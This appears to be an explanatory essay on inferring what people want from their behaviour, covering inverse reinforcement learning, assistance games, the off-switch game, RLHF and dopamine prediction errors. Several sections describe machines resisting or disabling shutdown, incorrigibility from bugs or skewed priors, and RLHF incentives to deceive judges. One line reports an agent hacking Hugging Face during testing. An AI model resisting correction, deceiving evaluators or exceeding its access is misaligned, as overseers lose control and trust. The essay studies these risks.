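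The shortest program also might not contain a planner and a reward at all. A person is part of a wider world, so the shortest way to generate her behaviour might be to simulate physics, find her in the simulation and report what she does. Modelling many people at once would favour whatever they have in common, perhaps a shared planner with different tastes for each person. Degenerate pairs would be much longer than this if they had to list everyone's actions separately, but they can use the same simulation and relabel its output. Nothing in the simulation is labelled as a reward, so a wider model could greatly improve the observer's predictions without settling which part of the person to call her wants.

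Even if the right pair were the simplest, its mirror image would be almost as simple, since "choose the lowest" is no longer than "choose the highest". The mirror image is therefore a more serious problem than the other degenerate pairs. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that no data will ever change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. Physics can have such theories too, but a physicist who only wants predictions can use either one, whereas a machine that acts on the wrong one of two opposite rewards will do the reverse of what the person wants.

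### The easy goal inference problem

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano poses the same problem without the theorems. He imagines unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks for any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. This is "easy" only compared with the real problem, where data and computing power are limited. He considers the easy problem wide open except in narrow domains where people are nearly rational and a simple model of their errors is good enough. He thinks IRL can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

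Machine learning researchers normally improve a model by making it more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person would also reproduce her mistakes. A machine can do better than she does only if it has a model of her errors to show which parts of her behaviour to discard, so Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". Researchers can't use accuracy to choose this model, because every pairing of wants and errors that is compatible with her behaviour is equally accurate.

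Christiano also doubts that there is a good answer to what a perfect version of a person would do. He thinks that if the brain is optimising anything, it is most likely reproductive success, which an assistant shouldn't pursue on the person's behalf. Cognitive science may eventually show that the question of what a perfect version would do was not well defined. This would undermine the premise that a person consists of a planner and a reward, but an observer who knew only the policy would never notice, because planner-reward pairs can be found to fit any behaviour, even that of someone who has no reward function.

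### Normative assumptions

People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. The theorems apply to these judgements too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation, called normative assumptions. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues that these assumptions are easy to overlook because they are built into the empathy people use to predict each other. Assuming particular wants and biases seems to improve those predictions, so working out what someone wants feels like part of predicting what they will do.

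In *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong defines a normative assumption as one that distinguishes between compatible pairs with the same policy. One example is Skalse and Abate's condition that a person takes the best action more often than any other, which rules out the gym-goer's mirror image. No observation could confirm such an assumption, so Armstrong treats it as part of the definition of what a person wants.

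He gives the example of someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. Her words alone don't show which she prefers, because speaking is behaviour too. If we assume that expressions of regret are truthful, she prefers the sword. She might still be someone who always does the opposite of what she wants, in which case she wants the sword and wants to lie about it, but fails completely. Suppose, though, that she can also improve her chances of getting the sword, and does. A planner that is good at getting swords but hopeless at lying is more complex than one that is good at both, so favouring simpler explanations becomes useful once we make a normative assumption. But the assumption that people are truthful doesn't always hold. People say they are delighted with presents from relatives when they aren't,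 and a full account of when to believe them would be complicated.

Judgements about error also depend on what people think ought to matter. In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, Armstrong compares three ways of changing how much someone will pay for a product: mentioning a random number, as in Ariely's study; having the seller insult or compliment the buyer in private; and having the seller do so while the whole world watches. He expects all three to change the price, but he would call the effect of the random number a bias, the effect of the public insult perfectly rational, and the effect of the private insult something in between. People accept pride and reputation as things to care about, but not random numbers.

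Shared judgements of this kind can exclude the most absurd explanations. Almost nobody thinks that people value paying prices close to random numbers, or that the gym-goer dreads everything she does. But people agree less about harder cases. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people violate the independence condition. Their subjects disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Asking people which of their own statements are biased or insincere doesn't solve the problem, because their answers may be biased or insincere too. An assistant that had to decide whether someone was too cautious or valued safety might therefore get a different answer depending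 on whom it asked and how.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare normative assumptions to the labelled examples that a machine learns from. One such assumption might be that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad. A full list would be far too complex to write out, so they expect programmers to try some assumptions, see what the machine infers, and revise them. Armstrong has also proposed starting from the comparisons people make in their heads, such as wishing to be rich rather than poor. A machine would combine these into a utility function, giving more weight to the preferences people endorse. Treating these comparisons as preferences is itself a normative assumption.

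Gorman and Armstrong warn against learning people's biases first and deducing their values afterwards, because a machine can exploit the biases. They simulated systems that recommend one video a day from a choice of 1,000. A user is more likely to finish a video if it suits their tastes, but also if it uses tricks that work on them, such as cliffhangers. A system given both the user's tastes and weaknesses, and designed only to get videos watched, succeeded about 77% of the time. Its users received an average reward of −2.4, compared with 0 for doing something else. Another system with the same information chose the video that best fitted the user's tastes. It got 46% of its videos watched and gave users a reward of about 3. Systems that started with only the tastes or only the weaknesses learned the rest and ended up behaving like the first system, so the order of learning made only a temporary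 difference. In this simulation, the system's goal determined whether users were better or worse off in the long run.

### Evidence about the mechanism

The theorems are about policies, meaning everything a person does or would do in any situation, including what she would say in surveys and interviews. They do not apply to evidence about the process that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player who holds a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards could beat her, but her opponent has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that he probably can't win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Her call in this situation is compatible with both rewards, even though they are exact opposites.

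Someone who could read the procedure in the player's head might be able to tell whether her play reflected a want or a mistake. One possible procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from her opponent's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. But this works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. Brain activity isn't labelled, so an observer would first have to establish what it represents, and then decide whether it counts as wanting. A later section considers how far brain recordings can help.

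## Acting on an uncertain estimate of what people want

A machine that helps the gym-goer has to act even though many reward functions fit her behaviour. If it can't learn anything more about her, the best it can do is average the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities, and maximise the result. But it can usually learn more by asking her, watching for longer, or proposing a plan and seeing how she reacts.

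### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described this situation as a two-player game, which most researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment, and both receive the reward r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the environment, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the machine's, and θ stands for whatever determines her reward. Only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a prior over θ and updates it by watching her.

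A robot that used IRL on someone who makes coffee every morning, and then adopted her reward function as its own, would seek coffee for itself. In an assistance game, it pursues her reward, so it makes coffee for her. IRL methods assume that the person acts as if she were alone, but in an assistance game she may do better to teach the robot if she knows it is learning from her.

For example, suppose a person needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She makes two items while a machine that uses IRL watches, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Let θ be 0.52. If she acted as if alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The machine would infer that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8, for a total of 47.84. If she makes one of each, her items are worth only 1, but the machine infers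 that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. So she does better to make one of each, even when the machine assumes that she acts as if alone.

Once researchers settle on a model of how the person behaves, the machine faces a partially observable MDP, an MDP in which part of the state, here θ, is hidden. To act as well as possible, the machine needs to track only the visible state and its beliefs about θ. Working out the best actions is still very hard in all but small problems.

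### The off switch

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a machine would let a person switch it off. A machine that is certain of its goal generally has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In their game, the machine is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

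Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

A person who knows the value and never errs will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a person, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

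Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e,

which falls to 2 when e = 0.4. If she errs more often than that, the machine does better to act at once. This is sometimes the right result, since a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. The pattern of errors also matters. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 and 10 at stake would err only about once in 22,000 decisions.

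More generally, let p be the machine's probability that the action is good. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10(p − e), so waiting is better only if p is less than 1 − e, the probability that she judges the action correctly. With a person who errs 5% of the time, the machine stops deferring once it is 95% sure the action is good.

A designer could keep the machine deferential by making it less confident than its evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. The calculation also assumes that waiting does no harm. In the example where the person never errs, any delay or interruption that lowered her utility by more than 4 would outweigh the benefit.

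### A machine that has finished learning

Deference therefore fades as the machine learns. This is harmless if the machine has learned the right reward, but Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that it is dangerous otherwise. Scott Alexander published an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell about this objection, known as fully updated deference, in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Yudkowsky argues that the machine has an option that the off-switch game leaves out. It can prevent people from switching it off, keep learning until nothing more is worth finding out, and then act on what it has learned. If it can foresee this, it has a reason from the start to resist being switched off.

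Russell replied that a machine would become certain of a very bad reward function only if its prior had ruled out the right one. He added that a slightly wrong reward function might do little harm. If pursuing it gave people 99.9% of what the right one would, they would probably still be much better off than through their own efforts. Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule people currently know how to state would produce values far from human ones, even given all the evidence worth collecting. Alexander concluded that the main disagreement is over whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nothing can correct.

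The results in the last two sections support Yudkowsky on this point. A prior that includes the right reward function is not enough, because no observation of behaviour can distinguish the gym-goer from her mirror image. A nearly correct reward function also doesn't guarantee 99.9% of the benefit, because giving a little reward to something that is only a means can lead to the worst possible outcome. Russell's argument is stronger while the machine still has a lot to learn and its model of people is roughly right.

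Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a single programming error can remove a machine's incentive to defer to a person. In its example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In one machine out of ten, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action even if the person orders it to shut down. The resulting 5% chance of −50 outweighs everything the person can gain in the other cases. If the machine has to obey shutdown orders regardless of its reward estimate, the person can get an average of at least 0.9. But the problem returns if the machine can avoid situations where the shutdown button works. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also avoids relying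 on uncertainty, by making deference a separate goal that ranks above the machine's task.

Even without a bug, a skewed prior can make a machine impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes from blocks. For shape A, the next block must go at the side. For shape B, it can go at the side or on top. A robot that uses IRL expects someone building A to choose the side every time and someone building B to choose it half the time. If its initial probability for A is b, then after seeing her put a block at the side, the probability is

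b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b),

which is still less than one half if b is below one third. So if she wants A and the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, it will build B whichever move she makes.

The robot does better if it interprets her moves as teaching. If she wanted B, she would put the block on top, because that rules out A, so if she puts it at the side, she must want A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning is enough for the best possible result in games where each goal has a distinguishing action like this. Real people may not be trying to teach, but the researchers argue that this robot would still respond more to people's actions than one that uses IRL.

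A machine may also have good reason not to defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. The user knows her operating system version, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
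|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person's best response is to approve only if she has version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person more information, or the assistant less, makes it optimal for the assistant to defer less often. In this example, the assistant could leave every decision to her if it could tell her which kind of code it had, but a powerful machine might know far more than it could explain.

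### Larger games and language models

Most early studies of assistance games involved around ten possible rewards or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rewards. A person builds a house in a world like the video game *Minecraft*, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct block earns a reward of 1 and each wrong block −1. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next action, and a search procedure similar to those in chess programs uses these predictions to plan.

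In a study with human players, the assistant scored 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for a program that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections, so when a player broke one wrong block, it would break others like it. Training it required a model of how people build. Models that assumed near-optimal behaviour, including one close to Boltzmann rationality, predicted real players' actions much less accurately than models based on imitation. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses. Its prior was therefore about right, so the experiment didn't test the objection about wrong priors.

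In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person and an assistant who play repeatedly while the person's preferences change. If both follow suitable learning rules, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. Under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

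*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied assistance games to language models. The assistant lists several things a user might mean, gives each a weight, and simulates how the user would answer a question. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's trouble in answering. This is the calculation in the off-switch example, except that it also counts the user's trouble. On simulated household tasks, with a language model playing the users, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

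Ordinary language models handle this decision less well. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models asked for clarification less often when they put more effort into reasoning. Newer models don't necessarily ask more often. In a task of placing the right piece, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that GPT-5 asked for clarification in 23.8% of text turns and the later GPT-5.5 in 8.8%.

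### Learning from comparisons

The most common way to train language models on human preferences is simpler than an assistance game. People compare two answers to the same question and say which is better, and a program fits a reward to their judgements. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

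This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β = 1, so a reward difference of 1 gives the same 73% as in the gym example. Fitting r is therefore a form of IRL in which the observed behaviour is judging. A judgement has no later consequences for the judge, so there is no MDP to solve. The fitted reward is still partly ambiguous, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question doesn't change the probabilities.

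In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, from about 900 comparisons of short clips. OpenAI used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People first wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked answers the model produced. OpenAI trained a second network on these rankings to assign rewards to answers, and used reinforcement learning to adjust the model so that its answers received higher rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

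The last step includes a penalty of λ times the KL divergence between the new model π and the model before reinforcement learning, π₀. The best policy for a question x and answers y is then

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + λ log Z(x).

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that two answers to the same question share Z(x), so it cancels when we put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers can therefore fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward network. This method, direct preference optimisation, relies on the same relationship between rewards and log-probabilities as the identification theorem for IRL.

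Learning a reward from comparisons still requires separating what people want from their mistakes. If judges miss an error or enjoy flattery, the fitted reward will favour answers that contain errors or flattery. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF gives models an incentive to deceive the judges, and that it discourages clarifying questions because responses are rated one at a time. They propose training language models in assistance games, where one model plays a user with a task in mind and another judges at the end whether the assistant has completed it.

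Some researchers apply IRL to language models more directly. Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), treated written answers as demonstrations and inferred a reward for each step of the text. The resulting models matched or outperformed models trained only to predict the next word, and gave more varied answers. Jared Joselowitz and colleagues used IRL to infer what reward an already trained model seemed to be optimising. They studied models trained to avoid toxic language, and the best reward they recovered agreed with human preferences about four times in five. They also found that different rewards could explain the same model's behaviour.

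### Written principles

Laboratories also write down how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2026 version has five main values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the greater emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude.

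People at OpenAI chose these values rather than inferring them from anyone's behaviour. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company surveyed over 1,000 people, which gave it their stated opinions about how models should behave, and changed parts of an earlier version where respondents disagreed with it.

Inference from behaviour has a smaller role, mainly in fitting rewards to comparisons and working out what a particular user wants. The Model Spec, described in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), gives the example of a model helping someone compare job offers. The model may consider that the person once mentioned wanting predictable hours, as long as it says so and lets them correct it. It should also treat feedback and context as evidence of the style a user prefers, but it should not adopt a perspective merely because it thinks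 the user would like to hear it. This restriction is a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense, since it determines which of a user's apparent wishes count.

### Whether language models already know what people value

Language models can predict how people would judge a wide range of situations, so it may seem unnecessary to infer values from behaviour. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. If he is right, researchers have a usable description of human values that nobody had to write by hand.

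This helps with part of the problem, because human writing is full of the normative assumptions people use to separate wants from mistakes, and a language model can learn them. It would not infer that the gym-goer dreads everything she does. But where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, predicting their judgements only reproduces the disagreement. General knowledge of human values also can't show whether this woman enjoys the workout or the trip there, so a machine would still have to learn that from her answers or her behaviour.

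The main reply is that knowing what people value is different from being motivated by it. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* describes learning human values as the easy step, because even a permanently misaligned agent would learn them for instrumental reasons. Swindlers, for example, often understand their victims' wishes well. The behaviour of current models supports the distinction. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and one of its AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. If asked, the agent's underlying model would probably have predicted that people would object.

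Barnett himself distinguished the two questions and claimed only that a good description of human values now exists. Developers can try to get a model to act on that description by using another model's judgements as its training reward, as Laidlaw and colleagues propose. The judging model then has to stay accurate on answers that the model in training has found by searching for high scores. It may predict human approval badly for these answers even if it predicts it well for ordinary ones.

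## Dopamine and the reward prediction error

An observer who could measure the gym-goer's rewards, or the value she places on being in a state, would not have to infer them from her choices. The best-known candidate to measure is dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain release into other parts of the brain. In many experiments these neurons fire more when things turn out better than the animal expected, and less when they turn out worse. Some reinforcement learning programs learn from an error signal of this kind, so an observer might be able to work backwards from dopamine to the rewards.

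### Temporal-difference learning

Solving the Bellman equation for V requires knowing all the rewards and transition probabilities. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton developed in the 1980s, finds V from experience instead. The learner starts with a guess for the value of every state. After each step from a state s to a state s′, it calculates the reward prediction error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

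and adds αδ to V(s), where the learning rate α is a small number such as 0.1. The sum r + γV(s′) is a slightly better estimate of the return from s than V(s) is, because it includes one reward that has actually arrived. Once the values are right, the errors average zero.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times, and one step later a monkey gets juice with a reward of 1. At first the light has a value of 0, so the juice produces an error of 1 and the value of the light rises to 0.1. The next juice produces an error of 0.9, and after 20 trials the value of the light is 0.88. By then the light produces an error too, because it improves the monkey's prospects without warning. With γ = 0.9, the errors are:

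| | When the light comes on | When the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning, juice arrives | 0 | 1 |
| After learning, juice arrives | 0.9 | 0 |
| After learning, no juice | 0.9 | −1 |

### Recordings from dopamine neurons

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, 55 to 80% of the neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one. They did not react to a fully expected reward, and they fired less when an expected reward did not arrive. If the reward comes late, firing dips at the usual time and rises when it arrives, as Schultz describes in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*. A neuron that only responded to pleasant events would not dip when nothing happens.

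Later experiments also matched the theory quantitatively. In a task with several steps, which Schultz reviews in *Updating dopamine reward signals*, dopamine responses closely followed the difference between the discounted sum of future rewards and the monkey's prediction of it. But the response to a cue reflects only the average reward it predicts. A cue for one drop of juice and a cue for an even chance of two drops or none produce the same response, so an observer could not tell from the response which one the monkey expects.

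Direct evidence from people is much scarcer. *Neural dynamics of reward probability coding* cites electrode recordings from the human substantia nigra, a midbrain area rich in dopamine neurons, where cells fired more after unexpected gains than after unexpected losses. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reports that brain scans have also shown prediction errors in the ventral striatum, which receives much of the dopamine. But these scans track blood oxygen, which is only an indirect sign of what dopamine neurons are doing.

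### Evidence from stimulation

Recordings can't show that animals learn from dopamine. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* traces the causal evidence back to 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner found that animals repeated behaviour that led to electrical stimulation of certain brain regions. Later researchers disrupted this effect by blocking dopamine. Optogenetics, a technique for making chosen neurons respond to light, has since allowed much more precise tests. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reports that animals return to places where they received dopamine stimulation and press levers for more, even if it comes with an electric shock to the feet.

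TD learning predicts this, because adding a fixed amount k to δ whenever a rat presses a lever has the same effect on the rat's learned values as adding k to the reward for pressing it. An observer who calculated rewards from dopamine would therefore conclude that the lever was rewarding, although it only switches on the stimulation.

Other results fit the TD account less well. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons as the rats learned which events follow which. Under that account, the stimulation should have added value to the cues before it. Instead, the rats learned to associate the cues with the events that followed, whether or not those events were rewarding.

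Depriving animals of dopamine tends to impair their performance more than their learning. *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference* (FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston, 2015) proposes that dopamine represents how confident an animal is in its choice of action. Simulations in the paper reproduce this impairment, as well as firing that resembles a prediction error and the effects of stimulating dopamine neurons. If the proposal is right, an observer who treated every burst of dopamine firing as a prediction error could mistake confidence for reward.

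### Calculating rewards from errors

Mineault and colleagues suggest that researchers might "back out" the brain's rewards from measured prediction errors, without the full machinery of IRL. Rearranging the definition of δ gives

r = δ − γV(s′) + V(s).

The difficulty is that the observer measures δ but not V. Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, lowers the return from any state s by Φ(s), so someone who has learned the values under the shaped rewards has V(s) − Φ(s) in place of V(s). Her error is then

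r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′)) − (V(s) − Φ(s)) = r + γV(s′) − V(s) = δ.

Every term in Φ cancels, so once a person has learned the values, we can't use her prediction errors to tell apart rewards that differ only by shaping.

The table shows this for the gym-goer, who may enjoy either setting out for the gym (a reward of 1) or the workout (a reward of 1.11). V(H) is 3.84 and V(B) is 3.46 in both cases, but V(G) is 3.46 if she enjoys setting out and 4.57 if she enjoys the workout.

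| Step | δ if she enjoys setting out | δ if she enjoys the workout |
|---|---|---|
| Home to gym | 1 + 0.9 × 3.46 − 3.84 = 0.27 | 0 + 0.9 × 4.57 − 3.84 = 0.27 |
| Home to bakery | 0 + 0.9 × 3.46 − 3.84 = −0.73 | 0 + 0.9 × 3.46 − 3.84 = −0.73 |
| Gym to home | 0 + 0.9 × 3.84 − 3.46 = 0 | 1.11 + 0.9 × 3.84 − 4.57 = 0 |
| Bakery to home | 0 + 0.9 × 3.84 − 3.46 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 3.84 − 3.46 = 0 |

Even if the workout is the only thing she enjoys, it produces no error, because she knew it was coming. The errors for the two outings differ by 1, the gap in Q that an observer could already infer from her choices.

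The errors contain some information that her choices lack. An observer who doesn't know β can't tell from her choices alone how large the gap is, but could compare the gap in her errors with the gaps for her other decisions. Her mirror image, the woman who hates the gym and tends to choose what she likes less, would also have different errors, −0.27 on leaving for the gym and 0.73 on leaving for the bakery. This distinguishes the two women only if a burst of dopamine means "better than expected". The main evidence for that is that animals repeat whatever they did before a burst, which is evidence only if animals tend to repeat what they like. The mirror image does the opposite, so the observer still needs a normative assumption.

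Negative errors are also hard to measure because dopamine neurons fire so slowly at rest that their firing rate has little room to fall (Niv, Duff and Dayan, 2005, *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*). If negative errors appeared at a quarter of their true size, the gym-goer's gap would look like 0.45 instead of 1.

### Watching someone learn

The two explanations of the gym-goer's behaviour do predict different errors before she has learned the values. Suppose all her values start at zero, α = 0.1, and an observer records her first trip to the gym. If she enjoys setting out, the error is 1 when she leaves home. This raises V(H) to 0.1, so the error when she returns home from the gym is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If she enjoys the workout, the error is 0 when she leaves home and 1.11 when she returns.

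An observer who kept recording could also track V, because each state's value is its starting value plus α times the sum of all the errors that have followed it. With V known, the rearranged formula gives the reward for every step.

This works only if the observer knows the starting values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that a learner who receives shaped rewards makes the same errors as one who receives the original rewards but starts with values higher by Φ. The proof is by induction. If the two learners' values have changed by the same amounts so far, their next errors are equal, because both include the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which comes from the reward for one learner and from the starting values for the other. Their values therefore change by the same amount again.

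Suppose that the gym-goer enjoys the workout, but that before her first visit she already values being at the gym at 1.11, because she used to go to a similar one. Her first two errors are

0 + 0.9 × 1.11 − 0 = 1 and

1.11 + 0.9 × 0.1 − 1.11 = 0.09,

exactly as if she enjoyed setting out and had expected nothing. The two cases stay identical on every later trip, so an observer has to know what she expected before the first one. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for Wiewiora's equivalence unrealistically strict, since both learners must have the same experiences. This limits its relevance to designing learning programs, but an observer comparing two explanations of one person's recordings meets the condition automatically.

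Experimenters can control an animal's expectations much better than a person's. They can use a smell that is new to a mouse, or give a monkey juice at random moments, when it expects little and the juice predicts nothing further. The size of the dopamine response should then depend almost entirely on the reward. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) used two monkeys' choices between gambles to measure their utility for different amounts of reward, and found that dopamine responses to the reward followed the same curve as utility.

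Another problem with keeping track of V by adding up errors is that animals also change their expectations by reasoning. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, trained 18 mice to choose between left and right. Each choice led to one of two reward ports 80% of the time and to the other port otherwise. For much of the experiment, one port gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds changed occasionally. After a mouse got a reward at the upper port, its dopamine response was lower the next time it reached the lower one. The mouse had apparently understood that when one port is good, the other is bad, so the value of the lower port fell without any error there for an observer to record.

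Dopamine in these mice looked much like a prediction error. Rewards affected the mice's later choices, but activating or inhibiting the dopamine neurons when the outcome arrived did not. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced both findings with a neural network in which one part works out which port is currently good and another uses prediction errors to learn what to do in each case. After training, a reward matters mainly as information about the ports. The size of a dopamine response may therefore still reflect how rewarding the water was without indicating how much the reward will influence the mouse's next choice.

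### Neurons with different discount factors

Shaping cancels only at one discount factor, so neurons with different discount factors might resolve the ambiguity. Masset, Tano and colleagues found such neurons in mice (*Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, 2025). They trained eight mice on four smells, which predicted water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. Some dopamine neurons responded strongly only to the smell with the shortest delay, while others' responses declined gradually as the delay grew. In the 50 neurons they analysed, the discount factor averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

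With a single discount factor, a small reward soon and a larger one later can give a cue the same value, so the value alone can't show whether the gym-goer enjoys setting out or enjoys the workout. Each neuron might instead learn its own values with its own discount factor γᵢ. Its errors for leaving for the gym and for the bakery would then differ by x + γᵢy, where x is the extra reward for setting out for the gym and y is the extra reward for being there. If the difference is 1 in a neuron with γᵢ = 0.9, either explanation fits. In a neuron with γᵢ = 0.5, the difference would be 1 if she enjoys setting out and 0.56 if she enjoys the workout. Two neurons with different discount factors would therefore give two equations for x and y, even after she has learned the values and without any change in her circumstances.

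A second model, in which all the neurons share one value function, fits Masset and colleagues' data about equally well. Rewards would be even easier to calculate under this model, because subtracting one neuron's error from another's would give (γ₁ − γ₂)V(s′), and so V.

Nobody has used either method to find out what a person enjoys, and both face practical obstacles. The observer would have to know each neuron's discount factor and how strongly the neuron responds to an error of a given size. Masset and colleagues measured the discount factors of 43 neurons in two tasks, and the correlation between the tasks was only 0.45. The neurons also discount future rewards steeply. With a discount factor of 0.56 per second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 0.3% of its full value, so these neurons would barely respond to the prospect of a workout that begins in half an hour.

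Dopamine may reflect more distant rewards in some parts of the brain than in others. Mohebi and colleagues report in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) that dopamine in rats reflects longer time horizons in the ventral striatum than in the upper parts of the striatum. Discounting can also change with circumstances. The Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025) describes a related study in which dopamine neurons in mice gave more weight to distant rewards when rewards usually came late, although the neurons kept their relative roles. An observer would therefore have to measure each neuron's discount factor and the rewards in the same setting.

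### Several kinds of error

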